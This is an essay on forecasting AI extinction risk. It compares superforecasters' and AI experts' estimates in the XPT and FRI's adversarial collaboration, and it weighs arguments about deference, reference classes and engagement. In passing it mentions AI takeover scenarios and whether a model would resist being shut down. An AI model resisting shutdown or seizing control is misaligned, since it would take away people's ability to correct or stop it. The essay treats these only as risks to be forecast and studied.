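The assumption only reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates for 2100 from about nine to six. It should have brought them close together if they disagreed mainly about when AGI will arrive. But the comparison is less reliable because the survey question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. Superforecasters' 1% is the same as their XPT median for extinction from all causes, so they may not have been thinking only about AI.

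Alexander also tried to work out what the superforecasters must believe. He guessed that they gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it arrived, a 50% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which makes the chance of superintelligence 40%. An overall extinction risk of 0.38% would then imply only about a 1% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrived. Alexander concluded that they must expect a dangerous AI to kill many people but not everyone, either because humans would win or because the AI would let some of them live. Almost any other plausible percentages lead to a similar conclusion.

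### Two theories of changing one's mind

Experts and skilled forecasters both disagreed with Alexander, and he found no fully convincing reason to dismiss their views. He distinguished two theories of updating, or how to revise a belief in response to new information. On what he calls the inside view theory, you consider everything you know, including the fact that the experts disagree with you, and report the probability that then seems right to you. If that is still 33%, then 33% is your honest estimate.

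On the outside view theory, it would be hypocritical to trust your own reasoning over the experts' when you wish that other people who reject expert opinion, such as those who believe that the moon landings were fake or that COVID vaccines don't work, would distrust theirs and listen to the experts. This is the usual outside view applied to yourself, where the similar cases are other people who were sure the experts were wrong, most of whom were mistaken.

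This argument depends on the comparison, though. One reader replied in Astral Codex Ten that passengers should trust pilots because they land planes successfully every day, but that professional stock-pickers do no better than chance despite knowing far more than their clients. Scientists agree on the evidence for the moon landings and can show a sceptic a great deal of it. Nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and the estimates of the XPT's two groups differed almost eightfold. Someone who rejects both estimates is therefore taking much less of a risk than someone who rejects the moon landings.

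Alexander considered two compromises. He could dwell on the outside view until his own judgment moved, or he could act on the experts' estimate but keep reporting his own, so that other people wouldn't count the experts' opinion twice. The second option helps anyone who pools forecasts, because an estimate that already defers to others adds less information. He chose something like the first and lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which he said was as low as he could make it go.

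Alexander still trusted his own judgment more than the AI experts', though how much more depends on how the two estimates are averaged. A weighted arithmetic mean of his old estimate and their 3% produces his new one if the experts get between 27% and 43% of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean of odds, they need only between about 14% and 25%.

Alexander said that McCluskey's account, more than anything else, held him back from deferring to the sceptics. He was tempted to defer to unnamed experts with unspecified expertise, but less so once he heard their arguments and recognised ones he had long considered bad. An outsider who can judge arguments should do so, but Alexander had a poor sample, because he heard the sceptics' case mainly from one participant who disagreed with it. Hadshar's summary of the teams' written explanations includes other reasons for low estimates, such as the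 difficulty of killing millions of people in remote places and the chance that governments will keep AI away from critical systems. These reasons may also be wrong, but they are different from the claim that recent progress is hype.

### Did neither group defer?

Alexander ended by joking that the experts and superforecasters had each seen that the other group disagreed and had refused to change their minds, so if he was supposed to follow their example, he should refuse to change his too.

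The joke is only partly accurate. The superforecasters did move slightly away from the experts, but the AI experts' drop from 6% to 3% covered more than half of the original distance to the superforecasters in percentage points and more than a quarter of it in log odds. On both measures, the experts moved further towards the superforecasters than Alexander did. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris not to make too much of the change. A standard test gave less than a 5% probability of so large a change by chance, but it assumed that the forecasts were independent, and these forecasters had spent months talking to one another. The loss of so many experts could also have affected the result, although Karger thought that those who left would probably not have changed their minds much.

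Individual participants deferred as well. One of the biology experts, replying to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, wrote that he had gone along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because he had little to contribute. That was sensible, but his answers added nothing independent to the crowd's opinion on AI.

Even if no participant had changed their estimate, the joke would give a bad reason for keeping one's own. When two groups know they disagree and neither changes its estimate, at least one is probably too confident. If Karger and colleagues are right that the participants were mostly looking for confirmation, the participants' stubbornness was a fault, and an outsider who respects their knowledge has no reason to copy it.

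### Readers who took a side

Other readers were less torn than Alexander. One took the result as a reason to discount the experts, since people whose careers depend on existential risk will naturally predict more of it, though he admitted he was not quite that cynical. Another thought the superforecasters fully understood the case for AI extinction and just didn't find it plausible. He pointed out that the arguments involve no long proofs or difficult physics.

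This is a fair challenge to Alexander's excuse that the participants needed more time. The excuse works only if the case for danger is strong but hard to explain to intelligent people in four months. Parts of mathematics are like that, but people who believe the same of the case for AI danger should be able to say which step takes so long to understand.

Other readers saw a failure of the superforecasters. One took part in the tournament and believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster, although he didn't consider himself one. He recalled a teammate who thought humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world, and he considered the discussion barely better than what he'd find on the ordinary internet. Another reader asked what forecasters would have said in 1935 about the chance that someone would build and use an atomic bomb within ten years. He thought the best physicists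 would have said zero.

The atomic bomb shows that a sensible-looking forecast can miss something enormous. But it is weak evidence against superforecasters, because the reader picked it knowing what had happened. A fair test would also include the technologies and disasters that people feared in 1935 but that never came. A forecaster who gave all of them a low probability might have done well overall.

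One reader suggested that AI specialists may give higher estimates because they forget that something else could kill everyone before AI does. A generalist who considers every danger has to allow for this. The logic is correct, but the effect is far too small to explain the gap. Even with a 5% chance that something else comes first, an estimate of 3% for AI would fall only to about 2.85%.

### How the figures went astray

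80,000 Hours' newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which promoted Karger's interview, gave the 3% and 0.38% correctly but called them averages when they are medians. It also reported that "both groups" saw about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over 1,000 years. Those two figures come from FRI's later adversarial collaboration, not from the XPT. The 30% is the estimate of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and it covers outcomes short of extinction, such as the death of half the population. A reader of the newsletter could easily mistake it for the long-run risk estimate of the XPT's superforecasters as a whole.

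Alexander mixed up definitions, which made the XPT results look more surprising than they were. He wrote that Toby Ord had put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 16%, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure for all causes. But Hadshar points out that Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. That includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if many people survive. Some of the gap therefore comes from the difference between the questions, but we can't tell how much without an estimate from Ord for extinction alone.

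The tournament never asked either group to agree on a figure, but people also tend to treat a group's median as a consensus. The statistics can add to the confusion. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that the intervals show how precisely FRI had measured each group's median, which could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if the group agreed closely on it.

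The forecasts are also older than many citations suggest. Participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. FRI's follow-up in May 2023 reached only a few of them, so it can't show what the rest thought even then. The 0.38% figure is therefore the median XPT superforecaster's estimate, as of October 2022, of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and should not be cited as what superforecasters believe today.

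## Does AI's novelty favour experts, generalists or neither?

A forecaster's track record is a good guide to their future accuracy only if the future resembles the period in which they earned it. People who fear AI often say it won't, because nobody has ever built a machine that could outthink its makers at everything. If they are right, the superforecasters' record on elections and prices is less useful than usual for judging their forecasts about AI. But it doesn't follow that anyone else's judgment is more reliable. People have used AI's novelty to argue for trusting experts, generalists or neither.

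### A record from ordinary times

The argument for the experts is that base rates go out of date when change accelerates. Suppose an event happens once in the first year of a decade and its frequency doubles every year. A forecaster who predicts the eleventh year from the average of the first ten will expect about 102 events, but there will be 1,024. The same method would have worked well in a steady decade and given the forecaster an excellent record.

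A generalist can spot a doubling in published figures as easily as a specialist can. Any advantage the experts have must come from knowing about changes that don't yet appear in those figures, such as a company experiment that worked far better than expected. The XPT provides little evidence that this advantage is large, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-run questions.

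Generalists can also abandon a base rate when they see a reason to. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) describes a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 15 December 2021, when 100 people had answered, their combined forecast was 34%. It was 45% on 28 January 2022 and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman works for Metaculus and picked a question that turned out well, and wars have many precedents and visible warning signs. Still, the forecasters moved towards the right answer without special access to information.

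### Most announced new eras never arrive

The argument for generalists is that people have often said "this time is different" and have usually been wrong, so someone who knows nothing about a subject can be right most of the time by betting against every such claim. Superforecasters have practised this kind of scepticism, while specialists hear every day about what makes their own subject special.

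This is a good reason to reject an estimate of 50%, but it hardly helps anyone choose between the XPT medians. An expert who says 3% already expects the disaster not to happen in about 32 cases out of 33. Supporting the superforecasters' figure would require showing that comparable warnings come true about once in 260 times rather than once in 33. That would take a list of several hundred such warnings, which nobody has.

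Past warnings of human extinction are especially hard to use as evidence, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to count it. Warnings of smaller disasters have this problem to a lesser degree, so the historical record is a better guide to catastrophe than to extinction.

### When expert intuition works

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. The two psychologists examined their disagreement about expert intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

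Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were responding to real signs, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

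Neither XPT group meets these conditions for AI extinction. There are no past cases of civilisations developing advanced AI from which to learn how often they survive. Yearly feedback is also nearly useless, because someone who predicts no extinction this year will almost certainly be right whether the risk for the century is 0.38% or 3%. Both groups can still mistake recent events for confirmation of their estimates, such as a run of quiet years for superforecasters or a run of impressive new systems for experts.

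Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", or skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging how well a company will do but not whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because success at short-term tasks makes people feel sure about long-term ones on which they get little feedback. An AI researcher may learn within days whether a training method works, and a superforecaster learns within months whether a government has fallen. Success at these tasks may make both too confident in their forecasts for 2100.

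One point in the article favours the experts. Klein regards noticing that a situation is abnormal as a sign of real expertise, and some doctors are good at realising that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness. AI researchers may likewise be the first to notice that a new system is behaving in a way nobody has seen before. But they could notice this and still be unable to estimate the risk of extinction, just as a doctor who recognises an unknown disease can't yet say how many people it will kill.

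The article deals with intuition, while XPT participants spent months writing down reasons and checking facts, so it doesn't prove that both groups are ignorant. Careful reasoning can catch mistakes, but forecasters still have to judge how likely each step is, and for AI extinction they often rely on intuition.

Kahneman and Klein also overstate how poor long-range political forecasts are. Citing Tetlock's 2005 book, they call the task "simply impossible" and say that his experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But undergraduates did far worse than the specialists in that book, and the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's later study forecast well even 25 years ahead. Some slow processes are evidently regular enough to forecast, at least for people who can learn from past cases.

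### Two starting points

A forecaster who uses past cases has to decide which ones count as similar. This reference-class problem arises even for ordinary political events. Tetlock gives the example of forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class gives a different base rate, and the forecaster can't determine from the data which one to use.

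FRI's adversarial collaboration found the same problem in the dispute about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports that the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents. On that view, humanity is in serious trouble once AI becomes much more capable than people.

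Both sides were therefore taking an outside view, since the concerned participants relied on a historical pattern just as the superforecasters did. Each pattern has obvious weaknesses. The extinctions of large mammals mostly trace back to a single species, ours, so they are closer to one case than to dozens. Humans also evolved, while companies design AI systems and can test them before release. The superforecasters' pattern, that the world usually changes slowly, depends on the period chosen. It describes most years well but is a poor summary of the change between 1800 and 2000.

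Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The median estimate of the chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned participants. The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, the concerned participants' median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. FRI says it still needs to explain why the skeptics expected such a long gap between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Some skeptics pointed to the need for physical as well as mental abilities, and to a "long tail" of tasks that would still require people.

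In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said there was significant evidence that the two sides' worldviews differed on more than AI, including how fragile the world is and how well regulation works. If so, knowing more about AI would not by itself settle the disagreement. An outsider who shares one side's view of history will probably consider that side more expert, and may mistake the agreement for evidence of its skill.

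### How far to trust a long argument

The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting. For example, FRI asked participants to imagine that by 2030 someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and that most people who had thought carefully about the solution agreed it should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic would not change theirs.

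This is not a clean test of trust in theory, because experts chosen by the concerned side would have decided whether the solution counted, and the skeptics may have distrusted those experts more than the reasoning. A skeptic at 0.1% also has little room to become less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. Skeptics would become more worried after real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities, even though theoretical arguments for the same dangers had not persuaded them.

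The skeptics have good reason to be cautious about long arguments concerning something nobody has observed, because without experiments a mistake in an early step can go unnoticed. But anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to argue this way, since there are no past cases to count. Forecasters who ignored theoretical arguments would usually be right, but they would miss every disaster that was the first of its kind.

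Whether people have tested an argument's steps probably matters more than how many steps it has. Astronomers can predict an eclipse with a long calculation because they have checked every part of it against thousands of observations. The argument that AI could cause human extinction includes steps that researchers can test on existing systems, such as whether a model will resist being shut down, and others they can't, such as whether a far more capable system would succeed. It seems reasonable to give the argument more weight as researchers find evidence for the testable steps, without waiting for evidence on the rest.

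Distrust of long arguments can also lead to overconfidence. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, stressed that extinction would require many steps, some of them very unlikely, and put the risk by 2100 at one in a billion. Nine independent steps with a 10% chance each would produce that figure. If Claire allowed a one-in-1,000 chance that this way of thinking was wrong, and a 10% risk of extinction in that case, the estimate would rise to about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as high. Anyone who doubts that people can reason reliably about the distant future should apply that doubt to reassuring conclusions too.

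Nobody knows whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than those who don't. FRI lists this as a question for future research. It also wants to find out whether the two groups would differ in the same way when debating other topics, or whether the difference comes from professional training or personality.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not use either group's figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a trusted model of how the world works, or by asking people to trust a personal judgment.

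Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparisons proposed for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because none of them shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists can estimate the risk with a model. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from these how often large ones should occur, and know enough physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. No comparable model exists for AI, where the main uncertainties are about technology and government.

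That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread within each XPT group. Someone who trusts the AI experts still has to choose which ones, because a quarter of them put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster could have a long enough track record to justify trusting their personal judgment of extinction risk. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different events, it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

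Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on their other forecasts hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a chance below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Superforecasters and experts did answer the same questions in the XPT, but only 45 of those were short-run, which is still far too few, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds even with the lower total.

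They go further and suspect the estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty for calling a real event impossible encourages forecasters to avoid probabilities near zero. The second reason doesn't apply to the XPT's long-run figures, because FRI didn't score participants' own beliefs. The Good Judgment Project also chose its superforecasters by the Brier score, which barely penalises underestimating a small risk.

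Narayanan and Kapoor still say that if they had to choose, they would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts, because past research found that subject experts forecast less well. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that skill at forecasting elections wouldn't carry over to predicting whether aliens will land. The research is also more limited than they suggest, since few studies have compared skilled forecasters directly with subject experts.

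They mainly argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly should give those companies a better reason than a stranger's hunch. They don't object to forecasts as research or as a help in private decisions, so an outsider who just wants to know what to believe could accept most of their case and still use the XPT figures.

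Hickman replies that policymakers will rely on beliefs about the future whether or not anyone writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay similarly argued that people who find the risk too uncertain to estimate can't also be confident about which policies would raise it. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. That criticism is partly mistaken, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that the probabilities given for AI extinction risk lack support.

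Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in 1,000 means the risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. If the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

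Hickman also thinks forecasts of AI progress over the next few years can show who understands the technology better. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasting nearer events such as changes in employment. But they think success at these forecasts would mainly show skill at similar ones, while Hickman would give it some weight in the argument about extinction.

Another reader of their essay raised a problem with basing policy on these figures. Estimates of asteroid risk normally leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, but estimates of AI risk can't leave out what people do, because people build the AI and try to make it safe. The superforecasters' 0.38% therefore depends partly on the precautions they expect. If a government took no precautions because the figure was so small, it would remove one of the reasons for the low estimate.

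### How much the answer changes the estimate

The debate over novelty may matter less to an outsider than its length suggests. Suppose the superforecasters deserve 70% of the weight if AI resembles past cases and 30% if it doesn't, with the experts getting the rest. If $r$ is the chance that AI resembles past cases, the superforecasters' overall weight is

$$w=0.7r+0.3(1-r)$$

and a linear pool, the weighted average of the two medians, is $0.38w+3(1-w)$ percent. Someone who thinks resemblance is 80% likely gives the superforecasters 62% of the weight and gets about 1.4%. Someone who thinks it is only 20% likely gives them 38% and gets about 2.0%. These two people disagree strongly about whether history is a guide to AI, yet their estimates of the risk differ by less than half.

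The result depends on the chosen weights, as the table shows. Its last row is for someone who thinks novelty cancels the superforecasters' advantage without giving the experts one.

| Superforecasters' weight if AI resembles the past, and if it doesn't | Estimate if resemblance is 80% likely | Estimate if resemblance is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 95% and 5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
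| 70% and 50% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The last row seems closest to the evidence. Novelty makes the superforecasters' record less informative, but the experts have no record on extinction to replace it, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold for neither group. Even the change in the first row is no bigger than the effect of choosing a different average. With the same weights, a geometric mean of odds gives about 0.8% and 1.4% instead. A change of this size can still decide a policy if the policy's threshold lies between the two estimates.

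The calculation also assumes that the two medians stay the same while the outsider's opinion about novelty changes. That is reasonable if the outsider has only been thinking about history, because both groups had already allowed for AI's novelty in their own way, but not if there is new evidence. FRI's survey after the tournament gives an idea of how far the medians could move. With 38% of the weight on the superforecasters, the pooled estimate of extinction by 2100 rises from about 1.3% to 4.1% when participants assume that AGI will arrive by 2070, although that question didn't specify AI as the cause. Evidence that AI is breaking with the past would therefore matter mostly by changing what both groups believe, and much less by changing which of them to trust.

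## Did the superforecasters engage enough?

Generalists can forecast an unfamiliar subject well only if they learn about it. Critics of the XPT doubt that the superforecasters did this for AI. They say the superforecasters had too many other questions to answer, met few people who could explain the technology, and dismissed the case for danger before they understood it. If so, their 0.38% estimate is little more than a first impression, even though they are good at forecasting other things.

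The charge implies that superforecasters should become more worried if they study AI for longer and with better teachers. FRI's adversarial collaboration partly tested this in 2023, and people still disagree about what the result means.

### A superforecaster's complaint

Much of the case against the superforecasters comes from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others. His *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) describes the tournament, which had 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. Karger has estimated the work at about fifty hours per person. Divided equally, that is about 50 minutes per question for all 59, or three hours and twenty minutes per question for 15, including reading, writing and arguing.

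McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But he thought the nearly three-month discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. When the teams exchanged written summaries of their reasoning towards the end, he rarely found anything important that his own team had missed. So more months of the same kind of discussion would probably not have helped much.

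Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't understand how an AI could ever grasp cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the man had other doubts like this that he never got around to describing.

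McCluskey also admits that he was unprepared. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought AI progress was hype. Later events partly vindicated him, as the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. However, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions the institute scored.

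The experts didn't impress him much either. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, but he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He wondered whether most changes of mind in the tournament were "the blind leading the blind". If he is right, the experts were poorly equipped to teach the superforecasters, which makes the experts' 3% estimate less trustworthy as well as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

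One of McCluskey's own changes of mind shows that engaging with an argument doesn't always lead to a better forecast. He had put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01%. Then someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count, the organisers agreed, and he raised his estimate to 2%. Most people would not consider this an improvement, since the new estimate was about 500 times both groups' medians of about 0.004%.

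### Slow exchanges between strangers

Other participants described similar problems in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had often changed his mind in conversation, but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a written thread where people reply at different times. He kept wanting to set up a group chat and calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast and usually waited more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous and their notes often looked hasty, and he gradually lost motivation.

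Karger read the exchanges as they happened. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He pointed out that critics of any study can say its participants should have worked harder, and he thought the XPT had got more engagement than any earlier study of these risks. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the participants engaged enough with AI. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

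An expert who commented on McCluskey's account recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, either by mentioning something they had not considered or by correcting a misreading of the question. Such changes may not show up in the published medians. For example, if a superforecaster raised their estimate thirtyfold, from 0.01% to 0.3%, a median of 0.38% would not change.

### Who stayed, and how far the estimates moved

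The superforecasters were at least more persistent than the experts. 19% of them dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts across all fields. McCluskey noted that 88 superforecasters and 71 experts of all kinds answered the question about AI extinction, and suspected that this imbalance put mild social pressure on the AI experts. Thirty-three superforecasters and seven experts answered an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment.

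The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. If a lack of effort had kept the superforecasters' estimates low, the most active ones should have raised their estimates the most. But participants chose how active to be, and people who enjoy long arguments may be the least likely to change their minds.

Dropout also makes it harder to tell how much the experts changed their minds. Suppose ten experts say 10% and ten say 2%, so the median is 6%. If eight of those who said 10% leave, the median falls to 2% even though nobody has changed their estimate. So the departures could have moved the median even if, as Karger thinks, the people who left would not have changed their minds much.

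Between the first stage and the last, the superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk fell from about 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap fell by just over half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell by only about a third, from 12 to about 8. Karger loosely described the ratio as going from tenfold to tenfold.

The two measures differ because the gap in percentage points depends almost entirely on the experts' estimate, which is much larger. When the experts halved their estimate, the gap roughly halved too. The ratio depends equally on proportional changes in both estimates. The experts' change alone would have reduced it from 12 to 6, but the superforecasters lowered their own estimate by about a quarter, so the ratio fell only to 8. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the gap closed by only about a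 sixth.

The superforecasters became slightly less worried after hearing the case for danger for months. This matters more for the charge of poor engagement, because people who had simply not heard the case before should have become more worried. Critics can still reply that the superforecasters heard it in hurried notes from people who didn't know the subject well.

### The adversarial collaboration

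Rosenberg and colleagues report that some readers thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments about AI, and others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Partly to answer these critics, FRI brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants from 1 April to 31 May 2023 to discuss only AI.

The skeptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other side, FRI wanted good communicators whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for recommendations, and then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of those it chose also had strong public records as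 forecasters.

FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. The two sides then argued on an online forum, where moderators started discussions and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

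The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics therefore typically spent more time on AI alone than Karger's figure of 50 hours for the whole XPT. However, many of the concerned participants had already spent years on the subject.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

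| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics didn't move in any clear direction. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and a sixth skeptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. The gap between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, and the ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 167.

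The definition of the outcome might have hidden some agreement. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary expected an AI takeover would usually leave many people alive and the economy growing, so he thought the definition would miss about three quarters of the takeovers he feared. A skeptic who accepted this view could have become much more worried about AI without changing the forecast. But the institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the two groups' medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, so most of them evidently didn't expect a takeover this century either.

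### Did each side understand the other?

FRI checked understanding by asking people to summarise their opponents' views, in the video calls and again in follow-up surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both groups did this well. They describe the project as moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement caused the disagreement. Karger went further in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, saying he thought they could reject the idea, although readers might disagree.

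One reader who compared the summaries found that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out an important point. The concerned participants had begun their own summary by saying that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely. Many skeptics thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps, while the concerned participants thought this of survival. People can repeat each of the other side's arguments correctly and still miss this kind of difference.

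People can also state an argument without being able to judge it. When FRI asked about the future price of computing power, one skeptic wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Eighty hours is enough to learn what AI researchers believe, but probably not to check the technical parts independently.

### Why some of the concerned became less worried

The skeptics' arguments seem to explain only part of the fall from 25% to 20%, because most of the people who changed their estimates gave other reasons. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were beginning to respond. Three of the six cited such responses. One halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18%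 after thinking harder about likely regulation.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as FRI defined it, and the third gave no reason. The debate may have prompted some of this thinking, but the project had no comparison group of worried people who followed the news without talking to skeptics. Such a group might also have moved from 25% to 20%.

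### What failed persuasion proves

A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in the collaboration started a debate about the result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records after many hours, he said, that is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

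He also thought that the two sides had different reasons to resist. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a strong motive to believe they are right. A superforecaster loses little by deciding that the risk is 2% instead of 0.1%. He said he would have read the result quite differently if the superforecasters had gone up to 1% or 2%, even though this would still have been far below the other side's estimates.

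This claim is narrower than saying the superforecasters' number is right. He didn't think they had shown they were well calibrated on extinction, and he believed that even a risk of one in 1,000 would justify more spending on AI safety. He also allowed for an exception if the case for danger depends on technical knowledge that superforecasters lack.

A participant in the collaboration replied that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they were skeptical. The failure to convince them would be very different evidence if they had been chosen at random. He added that the skeptics had built their forecasting records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records at least as good.

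A group's failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence against an argument if its members had already rejected it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks the argument for danger has a 50% chance of being sound. A random group of careful outsiders has a 40% chance of remaining unpersuaded if the argument is sound and a 90% chance if it isn't. If the group remains unpersuaded, Bayes' rule lowers the reader's confidence in the argument to 31%. For a group that had already heard and rejected the argument, those chances might be 80% and 95%, and the same outcome would lower the reader's confidence only to 46%.

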